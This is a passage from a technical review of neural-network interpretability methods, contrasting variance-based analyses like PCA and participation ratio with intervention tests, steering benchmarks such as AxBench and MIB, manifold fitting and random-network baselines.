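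The same design can also give different results in different experiments. In one of Yadav's experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 94.4 per cent and a participation ratio of 4.1. In another, a ResNet-18 trained on the same data set had an accuracy of 86.8 per cent and a ratio of 9.8. For ResNet-34 and DenseNet121 too, the more accurate network had less than half the ratio of the less accurate one. Yet across the 11 networks in the first experiment, a higher ratio went with higher accuracy. Different layers or training settings may explain the difference between the experiments, but a ratio from one could not have predicted accuracy in the other.

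### Adding noise and removing components

Yadav argues that the relationship is causal. The main evidence comes from adding random noise to the penultimate layer of three trained networks. As the noise grew, the participation ratio rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94 over 21 measurements.

Noise can reduce accuracy by pushing activations across the boundaries between classes, even if the dimension stays the same. Stronger noise raises the dimension and causes more errors, so the two changes must correlate. In ResNet-18, setting half the activations to zero raised the participation ratio by 41.5 and lowered accuracy by 0.86 percentage points, while uniform noise raised the ratio by 41.9 and lowered accuracy by only 0.43 points. If the rise in dimension caused the errors, the accuracy losses should have been about equal.

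DenseNet121 accounted for most of the large accuracy loss. The strongest noise lowered its accuracy by 75.7 points but lowered ResNet-18's by only 1.5, even though it raised ResNet-18's ratio from 9.8 to about 229. Yadav attributes DenseNet121's loss to noise spreading through its many connections, but those connections come before the penultimate layer. A simpler possibility is that DenseNet121's activations were smaller, so the same amount of noise overwhelmed them.

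A higher dimension need not reduce accuracy. The last layer of ResNet-18 computes ten class scores from 512 activations, and the predicted class depends only on the differences between those scores. Only nine of these differences are independent, so at least 503 directions in the activation space have no effect on the prediction. Noise confined to those directions could raise the participation ratio to several hundred without changing any predictions. Noise could also ruin accuracy while adding almost no dimensions, if it were confined to the other nine directions.

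Yadav also tried the reverse, using PCA to discard the directions with the least variance. In ResNet-18, accuracy barely changed when 16 or nine components were kept, but fell by about 3 points with eight. This is consistent with a ten-class network needing nine directions. The components beyond the ninth were dispensable, but removing them did not improve accuracy, so the result does not show that lowering the dimension helps. Yadav calls this reduction an improvement in geometry, even though the study's main finding associates a higher final-layer dimension with better networks.

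### What a sound validation needs

A convincing test would fix the estimator, the layer, the inputs, the scale and the expected direction of the correlation before anyone looked at the accuracies. Existing studies leave many of these choices open. Brown's team considered the last layer's dimension, the peak dimension and their ratio. Yadav proposed using the absolute value of compression when its sign differed between kinds of model. Such choices can produce a correlation by chance. With 13 independent networks and ten measures unrelated to accuracy or to each other, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one measure's correlation with accuracy will exceed 0.55 in size.

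The test should also hold out whole families rather than individual models, because a ResNet-101 in the test set would closely resemble a ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 used to choose the measure. A researcher could, for example, choose the measure using ResNets and VGG networks, then see whether it ranks vision transformers correctly. Results within each family also matter, because a correlation across families may only reflect which family is newest.

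Finally, dimension has to improve on simple predictors such as depth, width, parameter count and training loss. For a finished classifier, it also has to improve on the estimate from a small labelled test set. If the true accuracy is 80 per cent, testing 1,000 randomly chosen images estimates it to within about 2.5 points, 95 per cent of the time. A correlation across networks whose accuracies range from 58 to 86 per cent does not show that dimension can estimate accuracy that precisely.

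## Testing by intervention whether a direction or manifold is used

Changing a layer's activations and running the remaining layers on the result directly tests which directions inside a network affect its output. Comparing dimension with accuracy across networks cannot identify those directions. Intervention experiments have shown that the variance along a direction is a poor guide to how much it affects the output.

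### Variance and influence

Suppose that an output unit computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights w. If the layer's principal components are u₁, u₂, … and their eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂, …, the variance of the output is

λ₁(w·u₁)² + λ₂(w·u₂)² + …

How much a component adds to the output's variance depends on the component's own variance and on how heavily the output unit weights it. A component with variance 100 and a weight of 0.1 adds 1, while a component with variance 1 and a weight of 10 adds 100. PCA would still rank the component with variance 100 higher, because it doesn't use the weights.

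In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) built a case in which two features matter equally. They trained four-layer networks on lists of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The features were independent, and each had its own output. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new inputs.

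The researchers measured a feature's variance by predicting every unit's activation from the feature's value and calculating the share of the layer's total variance that these predictions explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which reviews these experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5 per cent.

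Part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features comes from the order in which the network learns them. It learns the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's variance keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap also arises because a network can build a hard feature from different intermediate steps, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. When Lampinen's team trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of its four digits, the gap disappeared.

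Features present in only 10 per cent of the training examples also accounted for less variance than features present in half. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier tended to account for more. But no simple rule corrects this bias. In some convolutional networks trained to classify the colour, texture and shape of objects, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance, while in ResNets it was shape, the slowest to learn.

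The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen's team used representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares two networks' tables of how similarly each network represents different inputs. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard features could even look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features.

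The 2025 paper adds the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Someone who recorded the calculation but didn't have the key would find no obvious trace of the numbers, although the result depends on them completely.

One way round the problem is to measure how each unit affects the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, calculated how much each channel (a group of units that apply the same filter across an image) in ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the predicted class. They did this for 50,000 images and averaged the contributions within each class. It took more principal components to explain 95 per cent of the variance in the averaged contributions than in the averaged activations. Some of this difference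 may come from the method, because it measures contributions to a different output for each predicted class.

Their removal tests are more informative. They used sparse autoencoders to find groups of channels associated with each class, once from contributions and once from activations. Eliminating a class required removing fewer channels when they were chosen from contributions than when they were chosen from activations. For the class "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected the others.

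### Keeping only the leading components

Researchers use several tests to find out whether a set of directions matters, and they support different conclusions:

| Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Train a new classifier on the chosen directions | They contain the information |
| Keep only those directions and run the rest of the network | They are enough for the network on the inputs tested |
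| Remove them and run the rest of the network | The network depends on them |
| Move activations along them | The output depends on position along them |
| Repeat the test on comparable random subspaces | The effect is specific to the chosen directions |

In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) took a ResNet-18 with 92.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, scaled its activations to variance 1 and projected them onto the leading principal components at each of its eight blocks. They then trained three new classifiers on the projections: a ten-nearest-neighbour classifier, one that chose the nearest class mean, and a support vector machine, which separates classes with flat surfaces.

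In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90 per cent of the best accuracy. In the second half of the network, the components needed to reach that accuracy held only 20 to 40 per cent of the variance. This is good evidence against using a 90 per cent variance cutoff to decide what matters for classification. In the early blocks, the support vector machine kept improving as Harley's team added low-variance components, so those components also contained information about the class.

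The other two classifiers gained nothing beyond about 100 components. Harley and colleagues infer from this that the curved manifold of activations probably lies in a subspace of about that size. The support vector machine's results weaken this inference, because they show that directions outside the subspace also vary with the class. None of these results shows what ResNet-18 itself uses, because a new classifier can adapt to the projected activations, whereas the network's later layers have weights fitted to the full activations.

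Projecting a layer's activations onto a few principal components and running the later layers on the result tests whether the network can work from those components alone. When Lampinen's team kept only two components in one of their networks, the network identified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only with four or more components. A researcher who tested only the easy feature would have concluded that two components were enough.

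The choice of inputs can mislead in the same way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The second attention layer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which it does by comparing two sets of vectors, queries and keys. The team reduced these from 32 dimensions to a few by applying singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to vectors from 1,000 training strings.

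With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. The leading dimensions captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but not the finer distinctions that the network needed on unfamiliar strings.

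Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time, keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions. For one head, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75 per cent of repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61 per cent in other programming languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so testing on new data does not always reveal the problem.

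Fitting the components to more varied data might help, but they could still miss a rarely used feature because it has too little variance. A simplification can also make a network seem more capable than it is. When Friedman's team replaced the bracket model's attention with a version that uses only the highest-scoring bracket, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings.

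### Removing components and moving activations

Researchers usually remove a direction by setting every input's score on it to the average. When Lampinen's team removed the leading components, the hard feature survived better than the easy one. Keeping those components had the opposite result.

Removal can give both false negatives and false positives. If the network has a second way to produce the same output, removing a direction it normally uses may change nothing. Removing a direction that carries no information about the input can still damage the output, because later layers may depend on its usual value, as is likely with massive activations.

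Moving activations along a direction tests more specific predictions. For each feature, Lampinen's team calculated the difference between the average activations with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of this vector. Moving along the easy feature's vector flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input and never changed its answer about the hard one. Moving along the hard feature's vector did the reverse, except when the step was extremely large. The network therefore used the hard feature's low-variance direction just as much as the easy feature's direction.

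Smaller steps were also enough to flip the hard feature. If a feature has two equally common values whose average activations are a distance D apart, its variance is D²/4. A feature with ten times the variance therefore has averages about 3.2 times as far apart. High variance may make a feature harder to disturb, but the network can use a low-variance feature just as well by giving it larger weights.

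A large effect from removing a subspace is hard to interpret without a comparison, because any big enough change will disrupt a network. Many researchers compare their chosen subspace with random subspaces of the same dimension. In a layer of 4,096 units, a random three-dimensional subspace holds on average 0.07 per cent of the variance. If the chosen one holds 5 per cent, removing it changes the activations nearly 70 times as much, measured by squared distance, and some of its greater effect could come from the size of that change alone. A fairer comparison uses random combinations of the leading principal components that also hold 5 per cent. If removing the chosen subspace still does more damage, the size of the change does not explain the difference.

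### PCA on two benchmarks

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for finding a concept's direction in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. They tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of four layers. In the detection test, they used the direction to identify text containing the concept. In the steering test, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model answered an unrelated instruction. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it was zero if any rating was zero.

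Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best, followed by fine-tuning. The difference between average activations with and without the concept was among the best methods for detecting it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either steering or detection.

The way AxBench uses PCA helps explain the poor detection and steering results that Barez and colleagues report for it. Wu and colleagues took only text that contained the concept, subtracted the average activation, and then ran PCA. If the concept adds the same vector to every activation, the subtraction removes it completely, and PCA can find only other variation in the text. In practice, some tokens express a concept more strongly than others, so some of its variance remains. These results are good evidence against using PCA this way, but weaker evidence against PCA in general.

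The method of selecting a direction also made a large difference for sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and name the autoencoders' features. Features selected this way came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and others, gives PCA similar help. It tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried digit in addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. The test takes the part of the activations that the method identifies as the carry and copies it from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, leaving the rest unchanged. If the method has found the carry, the model should answer 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

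*MIB* trains a mask on labelled examples to choose which principal components to swap. The mask can select any component, even one with little variance, so PCA supplies only a set of axes. Despite this training, principal components and sparse-autoencoder features generally did no better than individual units. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the labels to learn the directions themselves. PCA ranks roughly level with sparse autoencoders on *MIB* and below them on the other kind of benchmark, but neither benchmark supports the idea that components ranked by variance are the variables the network uses.

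Later entries did better by not assuming that one set of straight directions suits the whole layer. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations using different directions in different regions. On the benchmark's multiple-choice task, it beat sparse autoencoders by up to 15 percentage points, and it also beat PCA on a Gemma model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods with nonlinear transformations in a competition using the benchmark.

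However, a method that searches for directions with a large effect can find ones that the network does not normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Makelov and others on this problem. Suppose a layer's first unit is 1 or −1 depending on some variable, but no later layer responds to it. The second unit is always 0, but a later layer would respond if it changed. If an input has activations (−1, 0), and we replace its score along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the score of another input, (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). This changes the second unit from 0 to 1, and therefore the output, so the diagonal appears to carry the variable even though the network never uses the variable from this layer.

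DAS could select the diagonal, because it searches for directions along which swaps produce the predicted output. PCA would select the first unit's axis, which has all the variance, and swapping along that axis would correctly have no effect. A lower score for PCA can therefore be more accurate.

### Circles and other curves

PCA can also miss a curved structure if its plane holds little of the variance. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, look for a particular shape instead. They gave language models short texts about three people, each with a date, and a question such as who was born first. They recorded the activations at the end of a date and proceeded as follows:

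1. Give each date a number y from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December).
2. Choose a shape and calculate how far apart the dates should be on it. On a circle of radius 1, two dates whose numbers differ by δ should be 2 sin(πδ) apart, so New Year's Eve is next to New Year's Day and opposite the start of July.
3. Find the linear projection to three dimensions that best reproduces those distances.
4. Measure the mismatch on activations left out of step 3, and compare it across shapes.

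For dates, a circle fitted best in all three main models, which had 2 to 3 billion parameters. When the question was who was born in a given season, separate clusters fitted best. The scores for different shapes were often close, so Tiblias and colleagues repeated the fits on different splits of the data and used statistical tests to compare them.

A good fit does not prove that the original activations form a circle. If each month had its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and the months were all equally far apart, a linear projection could still map them to twelve points on a circle. It would work just as well on new texts about the same months. Leaving whole months out of the fit would be a more demanding test.

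Tiblias and colleagues added noise to these subspaces to test whether the models used them. This consistently made the models worse at answering the questions, while equal noise in random subspaces had a negligible effect. The result supports the claim that the models use these subspaces, although any subspace that contains the date would easily pass a comparison with random ones. The result does not show that the circular shape matters, because noise would destroy the date information whatever its shape.

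To test whether a model uses the shape, a researcher has to move activations along it. Engels and others (2025) found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and moved the starting day's activation to another day's point on the circle. This shifted the models' predictions towards the answer for that day. The shift is much stronger evidence than a circular plot, which could be a phantom oscillation.

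Moving an activation in a straight line can give a different result from moving it along a curve. The midpoint of the straight line from January to July is the centre of the circle of months, which is equally far from every month, while the midpoint of the path around the circle is April or October, depending on the direction. If later layers treat the centre as an uncertain date, straight-line steering will make the model's prediction less certain as well as changing the month.

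Sarfati and others (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match the distribution's mean and spread. With the spread fixed, changing the mean moved the average activation in layer 15 along a curve. Steering in a straight line between two points on this curve shifted the predicted mean but also widened the predicted spread. Steering along the curve, through the average activations for the means in between, shifted the predicted mean and left the spread roughly unchanged, at least over part of the range.

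The comparison shows that the curve's shape matters for precise steering, but it doesn't show that the model calculates with the curve. The curved path may steer better only because it keeps the activations close to ones the model normally produces. Sarfati and others also tried to build the whole surface of means and spreads by adding one curve for the mean to another for the spread. The result was accurate near the point where the curves met but less accurate farther away, so changing both quantities at once needs more than two separate curves.

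### Random networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The equivalent test for a neural network is to repeat the analysis used on the network on a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing.

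The paper does this with BERT, an early transformer language model. It feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialized copy, averages the activations over each sentence and runs PCA at every layer. Some components correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Testing 20 components in each of 12 layers would produce about 12 such correlations by chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove them.

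A probe on the same random network also beats chance, and this result is harder to dismiss because random layers scramble their input without erasing it. A classifier can still learn to tell sentences with "wonderful" from sentences with "dreadful". A linear probe could read the easy feature from Lampinen's untrained networks with at least 98 per cent accuracy. A highly significant probe result may therefore show nothing about training, so the useful figure is how far the trained network's result exceeds those of random networks. This comparison eliminated some false discoveries from probes and substantially reduced the measured effects. It also matters for PCA, whose counts in VGG-16 barely differed between trained and random weights.

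Intervention methods also need to be tested on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Sutter and others (2025) in which methods that match a network to a causal model, as DAS does, produced explanations even for random networks. More flexible transformations make such a match easier, so the improvements from nonlinear methods on *MIB* would be more convincing if the same methods failed on random networks.

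The right baseline depends on the claim. Randomizing every weight tests whether training matters, while randomizing a single block tests whether that block matters. A partly trained copy can show whether a structure appears before the ability it supposedly supports. Randomly rotating the activations can test claims about individual units but not claims about the spectrum, because rotation leaves every eigenvalue unchanged. One random network is too few, because the trained network has to score higher than at least 19 random ones for a result to be significant at the 5 per cent level by ranking alone.
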